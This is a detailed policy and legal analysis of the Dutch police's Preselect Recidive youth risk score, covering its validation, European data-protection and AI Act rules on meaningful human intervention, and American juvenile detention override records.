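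The bias can also make the score look more accurate than it is. In the same letter, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid accepts that tools of this kind may stigmatise. If a high score leads officials to prosecute a boy whom they would otherwise have sent to Halt, and the criminal record costs him an apprenticeship, he may reoffend as a result. The prediction would then count as correct in a validation study. Either bias is serious only if officials' response to the score changes what happens to the youth. The more the government relies on this defence, the harder it is to maintain that the score had little influence.

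### Reoffending as the police record it

Validation studies can measure only registered offending. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid acknowledges that its figures cover only young people whom the police picked up again, while much youth crime goes undetected. It concludes that the true share of false positives is probably below 13%. That follows, since some of the youths who seemed to stay out of trouble did offend and were never caught.

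But the same reasoning applies to youths with low scores. In group A, 600 youths have no new registration: 130 with a medium or high score and 470 with a low one. Suppose one in ten of them reoffended undetected. False positives fall from 130 to 117, as the ministry expects, but the number of reoffenders the tool missed rises from 130 to 177, so total errors rise from 260 to 294. Counting undetected crime would reduce total errors only if it were more than three and a half times as common among the unregistered youths with medium or high scores as among those with low ones. That is possible, but the ministry's letter offers no evidence for it.

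The choice of register also changes the results. Tollenaar, Blom and Mensink (2025), in *Ontwikkeling WODC-methodiek recidive meten op basis van politie-incidenten*, compared two ways of measuring reoffending in the Netherlands. They took everyone the police had dealt with for a crime in 2017 and looked for new police incidents over the next five years. They also took people whose criminal cases prosecutors or courts had concluded that year and looked for new criminal cases over the same period.

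The police data contained 17,500 young suspects and the justice data only 8,955 young people, mainly because many youths go to Halt and never enter the justice register. After five years, the reoffending rate was 5.3 percentage points lower in the police data than in the justice data. When the researchers left out incidents that the police had settled themselves or referred to Halt, the police rate was instead 7.3 points higher after one year and just under 5 points higher after five. So the rate depends on which youths the researchers follow and on what they count as a new offence. The 13% would also change if only new prosecutions counted as reoffending, because a boy with a medium score who stole again and went to Halt would become a false positive.

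The police register includes lighter offences from early in a young person's life, which prosecutors rarely see, but it mixes proven offences with unproven ones. Tollenaar and colleagues wanted to count only offences that the suspect had committed, but they could not remove cases that ended in an acquittal because their police data held no court verdicts. This casts doubt on Struycken's assurance that a registration stopped counting towards the score after an acquittal, since the tool drew on the same national police database. The police may have had another way to learn of acquittals and correct the record, but he did not describe one.

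A more serious problem is that the tool's inputs and the outcomes used to test it came from the same police records. A boy from a heavily patrolled street can have a longer file, and so a higher score, than a boy from a quiet suburb who behaves in the same way. If both steal again, the police are more likely to register the boy from the patrolled street. The validation study will then record that the tool ranked the pair correctly, when it had predicted where the police would be looking. An unknown part of the AUC of 0.73 comes from this effect, and a larger sample from the same database would not reduce it.

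### Officers and a computer in Durham

Even a mediocre tool may be worth following if the official's own guess is worse. Durham Constabulary, in England, collected forecasts from both, though for adults. It worked with Cambridge researchers on the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which forecast whether people in police custody would reoffend over the next two years. "High" meant a new serious offence, "moderate" a new non-serious offence, and "low" no new offence. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its forecasts helped officers decide whom to offer Checkpoint, a programme that gave moderate-risk people an alternative to prosecution.

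Custody officers made their own forecasts using the same three classes as the score, so researchers could check both sets of forecasts against what each person went on to do. The simplest measure is overall accuracy, which de Vries and colleagues define as the percentage of correct predictions.

An overall accuracy percentage is hard to judge without a baseline. With three risk classes, random guesses would be right a third of the time. If half of the people in custody committed no new offence, rating everyone "low" would be right half of the time but useless to the police. Overall accuracy also treats all errors alike, so rating a future murderer as low risk counts the same as rating a future shoplifter as high risk. HART's developers considered some errors worse than others, so they deliberately accepted more false alarms and lower overall accuracy in order to miss fewer serious offenders.

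A fair comparison of forecasters measures accuracy separately for people who go on to commit a serious offence and people who don't. Suppose that 10 people out of 100 will commit one. One forecaster identifies eight of them but wrongly rates 20 others as high risk. Another identifies only one but raises almost no false alarms. The second has higher overall accuracy, despite missing nine of the 10 offenders, because it is right about almost everyone else. A police force worried about serious violence would still want the first, while a lawyer for the 20 people wrongly rated as high risk would prefer the second.

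A tool can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the officer, because the two may be right about different people. If an officer and the model are each right about 60 people in 100, and both are right about the same 45, then at least one of them is right about 75. An officer who always knew when to trust the model would be right about all 75. An officer who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed would average 60, the same as before. The possible gain from weighing a score lies between those numbers, and it depends on whether the officer can recognise the cases in which the model is wrong. If he and the model are right about nearly the same people, there is almost nothing to gain.

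### The claim that a professional does better with the tool

In a March 2025 letter defending Preselect Recidive, the Dutch Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wrote that even after its decline the tool predicted reoffending better than a professional could without it. The ministry based this on international guidelines, the manual and the sources listed there, and the review committee said the same. None of this involved comparing the tool's predictions with forecasts by Dutch prosecutors or police officers about the same boys. The claim may still be right, since simple formulas have often matched or beaten expert judgement in other fields, but it applies a general finding to officials whose own forecasts the ministry never mentions.

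Another problem is that the letter compares the tool only with the unaided professional. If the tool does predict better than the professional, the obvious advice is to follow it, since every departure from it is likely to make the prediction worse. The government maintained instead that officials weighed the score carefully against other information. To defend that practice on grounds of accuracy, it would have to show that the professional and the tool together predict better than the tool alone.

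Struycken told Kathmann and colleagues that research favours structured professional judgement over an unstructured clinical view. He described structured professional judgement as a combination of the professional's view and an instrument. The ministry repeated this in January 2026 and cited two Dutch articles. One, by de Vries and colleagues, is about risk assessment in criminal law. The other, *Risicotaxatie in de Nederlandse rechtspraktijk* by Blaauw, Bogaerts and Spreen (2019), deals partly with forensic psychiatric centres. Since 2004 these centres have had to assess the risk of every patient under a court's treatment order once a year, with instruments such as the HCR-20.

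The HCR-20 structures the clinician's own assessment by having her rate 20 set items, on topics such as earlier violence, insight into the illness and plans for life outside. This makes her consider things she might have skipped, and it makes two clinicians more likely to consider the same facts. If research finds that this structure improves predictions, the likely reason is that it makes clinicians more disciplined in their judgments.

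The computer had filled in all ten variables of Preselect Recidive before the officials at the ZSM meeting began to talk. When Kathmann and colleagues asked about scientific standards, Struycken explained that a risk tool can become unreliable when different users rate the same person differently, and that this could not happen here because the police systems filled in the tool automatically. This is an advantage, but it also means that no professional rated anything, so the tool cannot have structured anyone's judgement. It added a colour to the discussion, but the rest could be as unstructured as before.

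Seeing a colour-coded score could help a prosecutor who tends to think the worst of boys with a bad attitude, because a green score might make her reconsider. It could also do harm if she sees red and stops reading. Research on clinicians who complete a long checklist cannot show which effect a colour has, because the checklist makes them collect the facts, which a prosecutor need not do to see a colour. In the Dutch youth system, Ritax is much closer to what that research describes, because a Board investigator rates the items herself. The evidence for structured professional judgement may well support Ritax, but the ministry used it to support the earlier step, which decides whether a boy gets a Ritax assessment at all.

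### OXREC and errors in the calculation

All of these studies assume that the computer calculates the score as its designers intended. In February 2026, it became public that this assumption had failed for OXREC, a risk tool that the Dutch probation service uses for adults. The justice inspectorate had examined the service's use of algorithms. *Vragen van het lid Coenradie* (Coenradie, 2026), a member of parliament's written questions to the government, cites a report by the broadcaster NOS whose headline stated that the probation service had for years wrongly calculated the chance that criminals would reoffend.

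This kind of fault differs from a weak AUC, because OXREC could have passed every validation study and still given wrong results once the probation service used it. Coenradie asked the government to confirm that algorithms only support the decision, and that the professional or the judge has the last word. That safeguard offers little protection against a miscalculated score. A probation officer can disagree with a score that clashes with what she knows about a man, but she cannot tell that a plausible score is ten points too high, even if she weighs the evidence carefully.

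The news raised the question of whether youth justice had the same problem. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota WODC-rapport ‘Jeugdige verdachten beter in beeld?’* (2026), an internal note for the state secretary, states that Ritax probably does not share OXREC's faults. It refers to earlier studies and impact assessments, and further checks of Ritax that were under way or planned for 2026 and 2027.

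Whether such checks would find a calculation error depends on which scores researchers use. If they recalculate the scores from the raw data, they test the formula but not the live system's output. If they use the scores that officials received, an error will show up as poor prediction, which they may blame on the formula or a change in the population. A tedious but reliable method is to take a few hundred real cases, calculate each score by hand from the published rules, and compare the results with what appeared on the screen. The printed rules for Preselect Recidive would have allowed this for nearly every youth, except those with a single housemate registration, which the rules did not cover.

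## The law and the official account: what counts as a real human decision

Under European law, who takes the decision matters more than how well a score predicts. Officials could break the law even with a tool that ranked every boy correctly if the computer in effect decided for them. The Dutch government therefore defended Preselect Recidive in the language of data protection law, maintaining that "meaningful human intervention" always took place between the score and its consequences.

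### When a score becomes the decision

Police files are covered by the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 11 of the directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person. A member state may permit such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The Dutch version, Article 7a of the Police Data Act, allows such a decision only if a person intervenes beforehand and the suspect receives specific information about it.

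In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which an official's click on "approve" would be enough to avoid the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks used its scores when they decided on applications. The Court held that the calculation was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though formally only the bank decided. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked.

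SCHUFA is a GDPR case about credit, but its reasoning probably carries over to the police, because the Dutch data protection authority describes the Directive's prohibition as comparable (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*). The Court has yet to apply that reasoning to a tool like Preselect Recidive. The authority summarises the judgment as covering a score that the bank almost always follows. A score's legality therefore depends on how its users behave. If officials at the ZSM meeting nearly always followed the colour-coded advice because of the colour, the decision may have been automated, whatever the manual said about their freedom.

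The prohibition applies only if the consequences are serious enough. In the authority's view, the extra time and trouble of a light, routine check do not normally affect a person significantly. A greater chance of serious consequences can, as can effects that last or carry over into another setting. A type of decision qualifies if it could have such effects, even if a particular person escaped them. A Board investigation of a 15-year-old's family, which presupposes a decision to prosecute, seems more serious than a second look at a tax return.

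### The American contrast: State v. Loomis

In 2013 a court in Wisconsin sentenced Eric Loomis, an adult, for fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge cited risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are a trade secret, to justify six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not check a secret calculation, that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the tool wrongly took account of his sex.

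The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in 2016. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a book chapter on human oversight, the court accepted that a score would raise constitutional problems if it were the "determinative factor" in a sentence. It found that this had not happened, because the sentencing judge had explained that other, independent factors supported his use of the scores. The court said that future courts were to receive a written warning about the tool's weaknesses and should feel free to disagree with the tool.

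The Wisconsin test is easier to pass than the European one. Suppose a judge follows the score in 98 of 100 cases and each time names two further reasons, such as the defendant's record and unemployment. Those reasons may well be enough in Wisconsin, although a judge could sincerely have found them after seeing the score. Under SCHUFA, the 98 cases would be a reason to ask whether the judge draws strongly on the score, even though every written judgment cites other reasons.

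The chapter's own objection is that a judge cannot weigh a score properly without knowing the reasons for it. Dutch officials were better placed to do so because they had the scoring rules, though they did not always have the boy's details. The Wisconsin court held that a tool that ignores the difference between men and women will misclassify both, whereas the Dutch ministry listed sex among the variables that might discriminate.

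### The AI Act, and whether it applies at all

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits using an AI system to predict that a person will commit an offence if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and Preselect Recidive remained in use for about ten months after that date. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

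The government could argue that the police scored only suspects, that suspicion rests on facts, and that people made the assessment. The preamble to the Act supports this argument because it addresses people whom nobody has reason to suspect. However, the exemption covers assessments of involvement in a crime, whereas the score estimated what a boy would do in future. It also counted his brother's registrations, which are unconnected to the stolen phone. The tool probably fell outside the ban, but only a court could settle this.

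Tools that assess the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling are "high-risk" under the Act when police or prosecutors use them. Providers of some listed systems can avoid that category by showing that the system performs only a preparatory task. The Dutch government described Preselect Recidive in roughly those terms. This exemption is not available for systems that profile people.

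Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the data protection authority cites it in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), its draft guidance for consultation. Under the article, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. This is a modest requirement, since an official may know about the bias and still show it.

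The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force that July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for reoffending tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The oversight duty therefore never applied to Preselect Recidive.

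All of this applies only if the tool was an AI system. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, and its preamble excludes systems based on rules written solely by people. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission also excluded very simple predictors, such as one that always forecasts the historical average. Preselect Recidive is harder to classify. Its makers derived the branches of the tree from thousands of police records, which is a standard form of machine learning, but the finished tree was a fixed table that a Board employee could apply by hand. It probably still qualifies as an AI system, because it was built with machine learning and the definition does not require a system to keep learning. The Dutch justice ministry avoided the question by placing the tool among instruments that were "high-risk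 or impactful".

A simple count replaced the model in December 2025. If officials chose to count five years of suspected offences and set the cut-off themselves, people wrote the rule and the AI Act probably does not apply to it. The government could therefore leave the scope of the Act by replacing a model with a cruder one. Data protection law still applies to the count. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains that selecting tax returns above a certain amount is profiling if the reason is an assumed risk, but not if a special tax rate starts at that amount. Officials count a boy's earlier suspected offences because they expect a boy with many to offend again, so the count is profiling too.

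### What the law adds for children

Article 11 of the Directive contains no separate rule for minors. The preamble states only that authorities should adopt specific safeguards for the data of vulnerable people such as children. The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, but this duty has also been postponed.

Children's rights law sets stronger rules than data law. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, gives the child a right to be heard, and asks states to deal with young suspects without court proceedings where appropriate. A 2016 EU directive on children in criminal proceedings gives them a right to an individual assessment of their personality, maturity and family background. Qualified staff must carry out the assessment with the child closely involved,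 in principle before the indictment, although states may make exceptions.

Ritax resembles that assessment because an investigator talks to the boy and his parents, whereas the police score is calculated without anyone speaking to him. The government could reply that the score only helped to decide who needed the longer inquiry, and that sparing a child an intrusive investigation can be in his interest. That is a fair use of an exception if officials consider the individual child before they apply it. But if they rely on a green square alone, the calculation determines that he does not get the assessment.

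### The five conditions and what "meaningful" requires

The authority wrote its advice of October 2024 for the state secretary responsible for taxation, who wanted to know whether the tax service could let computers select returns for checking. It had not investigated any agency's practice. It concluded that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they meet five conditions:

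1. They have examined the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
2. They check periodically whether discrimination occurs all the same.
3. The selection has consequences for a person only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
5. The person can find out about the selection.

Under the third condition, a government that can show the intervention is meaningful does not need a specific statute with its own safeguards. Parliament would have to debate such a statute and could refuse it.

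The authority considers an intervention meaningful only if the official knows how the selection works, understands how it shapes the final decision, and can judge whether it was right in the case at hand. The agency must also be able to account for this, so that the person selected can defend himself in court. The authority adds that vulnerable groups may need extra safeguards.

The Dutch data protection authority then developed the idea of meaningful human intervention in separate guidance, first as a consultation draft in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the draft covered the Law Enforcement Directive as well as the GDPR, with chapters on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in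 algorithmic decisions* reports that assessors need the authority to override the computer, and that time pressure or an unclear screen can affect the outcome. Under the final text of 23 July 2025, assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary.

A prosecutor can have the legal power to overrule any colour-coded risk score and still not meet the standard for a real human decision. If she has four minutes for each case, sees a yellow square without the reasons for it, and has never read the chapter on the decision tree, she cannot judge whether yellow is the right score for the young suspect.

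### The letter of March 2025, condition by condition

In January 2025 the state secretary, Struycken, promised to explain to parliament how Preselect Recidive met the five conditions, and he did so in the letter of 6 March. He noted in a footnote that the conditions concern the GDPR, that police data fall under the Police Data Act, and that nobody had adapted them to that Act. The government would use the conditions as a guide.

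On the first condition, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid relied on the university research behind the tool and on the independent committee that reviews it. Research can show that a variable predicts reoffending, but a data protection impact assessment is meant to determine whether officials may treat a boy differently because of that variable. Struycken admitted to Kathmann and colleagues that nobody had ever carried one out for the tool then in use, so it did not meet the first condition. Such assessments have been compulsory since 2018, but the police carried them out only for new or revised instruments. In 2023 the police did check the quality of the sources behind their risk tools and found no need for changes. The ministry planned an impact assessment for the revised version, together with a broader one on human rights, which Ritax had already passed in October 2024.

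The ministry answered the second condition with its cycle of validation studies. These test whether the variables still predict reoffending, but a variable that predicts well can also discriminate. The ministry partly accepted this when it asked the researchers to re-examine housemate registrations and sex. That request was a real step towards meeting the condition, though it came twelve years after the police began using the tool.

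The government made its firmest claim on the third condition, stating without qualification that meaningful human intervention took place. It wrote that the partners in the ZSM meeting weighed the score carefully against other information and that people took the decision. It cited two pages of the manual as its source, but a manual shows only what officials are supposed to do. The ministry also promised an additional work instruction on the variables under review. That instruction had not yet been written, so it could not show how officials had handled the score until then.

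On the same day, 6 March, Struycken sent parliament a second letter, about the SCHUFA judgment. In it, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid accepted that human intervention alone is not enough and repeated the authority's test that the official must know how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision. The letter on Preselect Recidive did not apply this test. It described who attended the meeting and what other information they had, but not what they knew about the score. Applying the test would have been awkward because the manual did not mention that the prosecutor had access to the detailed report. Prosecutors could still have asked the police officer in the meeting, and perhaps some did.

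For the fourth condition, the ministry again cited the manual, which limited the score to deciding whether further assessment was needed. It conceded that some users had gone beyond this, which may matter more than the ministry suggested. The authority considers it likely that a selection has a significant effect as soon as a system automatically stores or shares the result for other purposes, and forbids this without a specific law. The ministry did not report how people made the local lists, so it is unclear whether this rule applies to them.

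The government fell furthest short on the fifth condition, because it told only some of the youths about their score. It agreed that all of them should know around the time of the meeting, when the information could still be useful. It planned to arrange this with the new version, which was never used.

The ministry concluded from this that the tool "largely" met the five conditions, although it said that one had not yet been met for the current tool and another was met only for some youths. The other conditions depended on the third, because a careful official can catch a discriminatory or wrong score before it does harm.

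Yet neither the letter nor the replies to parliament state how often officials departed from the score's advice. Kathmann and Mutluer had asked how the government guaranteed valuable human intervention. Struycken answered by describing the meeting and citing research in favour of combining professional judgement with an instrument. He described no case in which the officials had seen a high score and decided against further assessment. Such cases may have been common, but parliament could not tell from his answer.

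### The refusal of a right to object

The two members of parliament also asked whether young people, parents and lawyers could object if they suspected that the algorithm had led to a wrong outcome. Struycken said no, because no decision rested on the score alone.

This is a defensible reading of Article 11, since its special safeguards apply to solely automated decisions, but it is a weak reason for having no procedure for disputing the score. A witness statement is seldom the only evidence either, yet a suspect may dispute it, because one false piece of evidence can change a decision even if the rest is true. The score did help guide the decision here, as Struycken told Kathmann and colleagues.

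Suppose the two incidents attributed to the brother actually involved a former tenant, and the police registered them at the wrong address. Without them, the boy with the stolen phone would be scored as low risk. The officials at the meeting cannot easily see the mistake, but his mother would spot it quickly. European law gives people the right to have inaccurate police data corrected, whether or not a computer made the decision. But she can use that right only if somebody tells her that the incidents counted towards his score.

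The government had practical reasons for its position. A formal appeal against a preparatory step could delay a process in which children already wait too long, and a lawyer can still contest the prosecution or the punishment. But even without a full appeal, the police could have shown the family the ten facts and given them a few days to point out errors. This would also have produced a record of mistakes, which the government lacked.

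The refusal also depended on the third condition. In the government's view, a young suspect did not need to object because officials weighed the score. The evidence that they did so was an instruction in a manual.

### The motion and the reply

On 4 September 2025 Lahlah and three other members proposed a motion asking the government to find out how many young people had wrongly received a raised score, talk to the data protection authority about the tool's risks, and evaluate the tool's use. Parliament adopted it four days later. Struycken's successor, Rutte, answered on 16 January 2026, after the police had stopped using the tool.

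He met the first request, under protest, by giving the 13% figure. He promised little in response to the second. Because the old tool was no longer in use, he discussed only the risks of its successor. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wrote that a conversation with the authority "can" be one of the measures. Parliament had asked for that conversation, but the reply does not report that it took place.

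The third answer is the most relevant to whether officials weighed the score. The ministry responded to the motion's request for an evaluation of the tool's use by pointing to the 2023 and 2024 studies, which examined how well the model predicted and how to improve it, but not what officials did with the result. The police are to monitor the revised version continuously, but the ministry did not say whether they will record departures from its advice. The ministry also did not test the interim count against the five conditions, although officials have been using that count since December.

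### Prohibition or equal treatment

Some critics want a ban rather than better safeguards. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration, however much people are involved in the final decision. Its definition covers any estimate of how likely a person is to break the law, and the ban would include systems based on simple rules. It would therefore apply to both the interim count and Preselect Recidive, and the dispute over what qualifies as AI would no longer matter.

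Amnesty International gives three reasons why even meaningful human intervention is not enough. First, the selection treats people differently before any official looks at the case. Second, profiling helps produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. If the Board investigates the families of boys with yellow squares, it will find more problems in those families than in the ones it never visits, and the findings will appear to justify the colour. Third, nobody has solved automation bias.

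The second reason is strong, because even careful handling of a single file does not remove the effect. The first is weaker when an official corrects the score, although the label may remain in the system. The strength of the third is an empirical question, since it depends on how often people follow a wrong score. Amnesty also argues that crime cannot be predicted at the level of the individual. This goes too far if it means that such tools do no better than chance, since the validation studies found otherwise, even if biased police records account for part of their result. Amnesty's better point is that ranking people correctly prevents no offences unless someone does something useful in response.

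The government's main argument for using a tool is equal treatment, because without one an official's first impression of a boy may have too much influence on the decision. The review committee and several of the partner organisations shared this concern. If scores were banned, officials would still make predictions in their heads, where nobody can inspect the variables. Members of parliament could attack the housemate variable because it was printed in a manual, but there is no record to challenge when a prosecutor thinks "I know that family".

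But the tool could make treatment equal only for boys with the same police file. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the defence, which played down the score's influence, because a score can even out differences between officials only if it changes some of their decisions.

### What documents can prove

Official accounts often infer from a person's involvement that she exercised real judgement. In June 2026 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2026), in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, reported on a study of Dutch public service agencies, which process things like applications and tax returns rather than criminal suspects. The ministry said that an employee handled every selected file before any decision with legal effect. "In other words", it concluded, meaningful human intervention always took place, but an employee's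 involvement alone does not establish that. The agencies' own network, the NPD (2026), was more careful in *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, noting that the study was not representative and that some agencies were still working out which risk tools they had.

It is easier to disprove from documents that officials really weigh the score than to prove it. If an official could not see why a boy scored yellow, or had no power to depart from the advice, her intervention was not meaningful, and a manual or a screenshot may be enough to show this. Even if the documents are in order, she may still have copied the colour every time. A rule that tells officials to weigh a score shows that they were allowed to, and that somebody can hold them to account if they did not.

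The SCHUFA judgment makes this gap a legal problem for governments as well as a scientific one. If a government denies that its officials draw strongly on a score, it is making a claim about thousands of decisions, and a judge who wanted to test that claim would ask for the records.

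## Override and agreement records: how often officials depart from a score

Many American counties record whether officials follow a risk score when the police bring in an arrested minor. An intake officer, usually from the probation service, fills in a form and decides whether the youth goes home or waits for his court date in a locked facility. As at the ZSM meeting, this decision comes soon after the police have dealt with the suspect and before any court has found him guilty. The stakes are higher than at ZSM, though, and the score covers a shorter period. It estimates how likely the youth is to commit a new offence or fail to appear in court before his case ends, usually within weeks or months.

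### Points, cut-offs and signatures

The Annie E. Casey Foundation, an American charity, has promoted these forms since 1993 as a way to lock up fewer children. Its guide *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (Steinhart, 2006) reproduces the form from Santa Clara County, California. The officer gives points for the most serious current offence and for the youth's record, then adds or subtracts up to three points for aggravating or mitigating facts. A total of 0 to 6 means release, 7 to 9 means restricted release, such as home detention, and 10 or more means a locked facility.

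If the theft counts as a misdemeanour, the boy with the stolen phone gets three points. He loses one because his mother can collect him and another because the police have not arrested him in the past year, so he scores one and goes home. His brother and his bicycle do not affect the score. Another boy steals a car while under court supervision for an earlier felony. He gets five points for the theft and five for the supervision. If his mother can collect him, he loses a point and gets home detention with a score of nine. If nobody can reach her, his score stays at ten and the officer may lock him up.

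The mother can also matter after the officer has added up the points. The form lists reasons for detaining a low-scoring youth, and the first is that the officer cannot find a parent. The others are that a parent refuses to take the child, that the child refuses to go home, and "other", with a line for an explanation. A supervisor has to sign. So even the boy with one point can spend the night in a cell because his mother works a late shift and does not answer her phone. Some youths, such as those with certain arrest warrants, are detained whatever they score because local policy or state law requires it.

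Steinhart reports that officers rarely release a youth who scores high enough for detention. They often detain youths whose scores qualify them for release, which he treats as a fault in the system. Advisers to the foundation's programme set a ceiling of 15 to 20% for such overrides, and he considers anything above 25% a sign that the system needs immediate repair. Counties that had just introduced a form often exceeded 50%. He says the rate should be a share of the youths who qualified for release, because only they could have been detained despite their scores.

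Later guidance is even stricter. According to a checklist from the National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges (NCJFCJ, 2021), officials should record the reason for each override, track how often overrides occur and get a supervisor's approval. NCJFCJ (2025) advises judges to eliminate or severely limit overrides of detention screening. In California, the Orange County Probation Department's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022) allows only supervisors and managers to override the result.

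This advice seems at odds with the European standard of meaningful human intervention, which requires officials to be able to depart from a score. American reformers introduced the forms to stop officers from jailing low-risk children on a gut feeling, and they suspect that officers who override a score are acting on gut feeling again, so they would be pleased to see a county with an override rate of 2%. The same rate would alarm a European regulator, who worries about officers who never disagree with the computer.

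### Nebraska's 5,604 screenings

The most detailed recent record comes from the *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study* (Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025), which examined 5,604 screenings from July 2019 to June 2024. A probation officer interviews the youth, a parent and the police, and scores the form. At six to nine points, the recommendation is release with conditions or to an alternative such as electronic monitoring, and at ten or more it is detention. The officer can make the recommendation stricter or more lenient with a supervisor's approval. A judge then reviews any detention or alternative, normally within two days.

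Officers followed the form's recommendation in 60% of cases, chose something stricter in 33% and something milder in 7%. The same study also compares the youths' risk classes with what the officers chose:

| Risk class | Release | Alternative or conditions | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 690 | 389 | 290 |
| Moderate | 84 | 1,278 | 777 |
| High | 28 | 232 | 1,828 |

By this count, the form's class and the officer's choice match in 68% of cases instead of 60%. Hamilton and colleagues do not explain the gap, but nearly all of it comes from upward overrides. A likely reason is that the form distinguishes two kinds of detention, "staff secure" at 10 or 11 points and fully locked at 12 or more, while the table merges them. An officer who moves a youth from staff secure to locked detention has overridden the form, but the table shows agreement. The agreement rate therefore depends on how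 finely the researchers divide the options.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Officers detained 1,067 youths with a low or moderate score, or 19% of everyone screened, which would fall within the 15 to 20% ceiling. But only 3,508 youths qualified for release or an alternative, and officers detained 30% of those, well above the level at which Steinhart calls for repairs.

State law seems to leave little room for officers to depart from the score this often. The Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Detention; factors* (2023) provides that a youth "shall be released", with or without an alternative to detention, if the screening shows that detention is not required. But the section is subject to the general legal grounds for detention, so an officer may have had a lawful reason in many of the 1,067 cases.

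Practice also varied within the state, even though officers used the same form under the same law. In one of the 12 districts, officers followed the form in 87% of cases. In another, they followed it in 34% and chose something stricter in almost all the rest.

The newest figures suggest that little has changed. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Juvenile Probation Quarterly Outcome Report* (2026) lists 429 screenings from April to June 2026. It appears to show that 61% of detained youths met the form's criteria, compared with 63% in the table above.

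### The reasons officers gave

Hamilton and colleagues also held focus groups with 30 probation officers, and with managers, police, lawyers and judges. Many of the reasons for overrides had little to do with whether the officer believed the score. Warrants were a primary reason. 41% of the youths came in on a warrant, and officers in some districts said that their judges expected them to detain every one. Other officers had to hold a youth from another state, with no charges against him, until his parents arrived. Some districts had no staff-secure facility, so officers had to move a youth who scored 10 to a more or less restrictive placement. Officers sent some high-scoring youths home because nobody could drive them to a shelter or no shelter had a bed.

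In other cases the officer knew something that the form left out. Parents were often the victims, and officers did not want to send a boy back to the house he had just smashed up. Officers also released high-scoring youths whom they already supervised, because they knew them and what help they were getting. Only overrides based on this kind of knowledge involve weighing the score against the case, but an override rate also counts those caused by full shelters and standing orders from judges.

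The Indiana Youth Justice Oversight Committee's *Report of Local Policies & Procedures Regarding the Use of Secure Detention* (2025) illustrates the same problem. From July 2024 to June 2025, Indiana counties made 5,946 assessments with the state's tool and detained 79% of high-risk, 57% of moderate-risk and 46% of low-risk youths. The committee presents these rates as proof that officials use the tool effectively, but officials could have produced the same pattern without looking at the score, since a serious charge or a long record can both raise a score and lead an official to detain. Some youths were also assessed with a second tool, and counties detained only 59% of those for whom it recommended detention. Some of these departures may not reflect independent judgement, because 82% of the counties surveyed had at some point decided to detain a youth and been unable to, for instance because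 the facility was full.

The Nebraska focus groups also showed how an officer can change a recommendation without recording an override. The form has an "other" line worth one aggravating point, and one officer described using it "if I need that one point for whatever I want". A violent felony gives 12 points, enough for detention, and any other felony gives six. Officers disagreed about which felonies were violent, so two boys caught in the same stolen car could get different recommendations depending on who filled in each form. Police officers sometimes asked how to change the charge to get a different outcome.

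In all these cases the file shows agreement, because the official has adjusted the score to fit the decision. Officials at the ZSM meeting could not do this as easily, since the computer filled in Preselect Recidive from police records. However, a police officer could change the score unintentionally through the category they chose when registering an incident.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

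Supporters of overrides argue that they let officials use facts that the tool ignores. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* gives the examples of a youth's behaviour towards officials and a history of abuse by his parents. The article also notes that few researchers have tested whether overrides improve predictions for young people.

In *Exceptions to the Rule?* (2013), Chappell, Maggard and Higgins studied which youths received overrides in one American jurisdiction that used the foundation's model. The consistent predictors were the seriousness of the offence, the prior record, a history of escaping or running away, and age. Forms of this kind already give points for the first three, so an officer who raises a boy's level because of his record may be counting the record twice.

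The researchers also found that African American youths were less likely than others to receive mitigating overrides, which work in a youth's favour. Female youths were less likely to receive mandatory overrides, which a rule imposes regardless of the officer's view. The first result is more troubling because it suggests that discretion helped some groups more than others, although African American youths may also have differed in ways the study did not measure.

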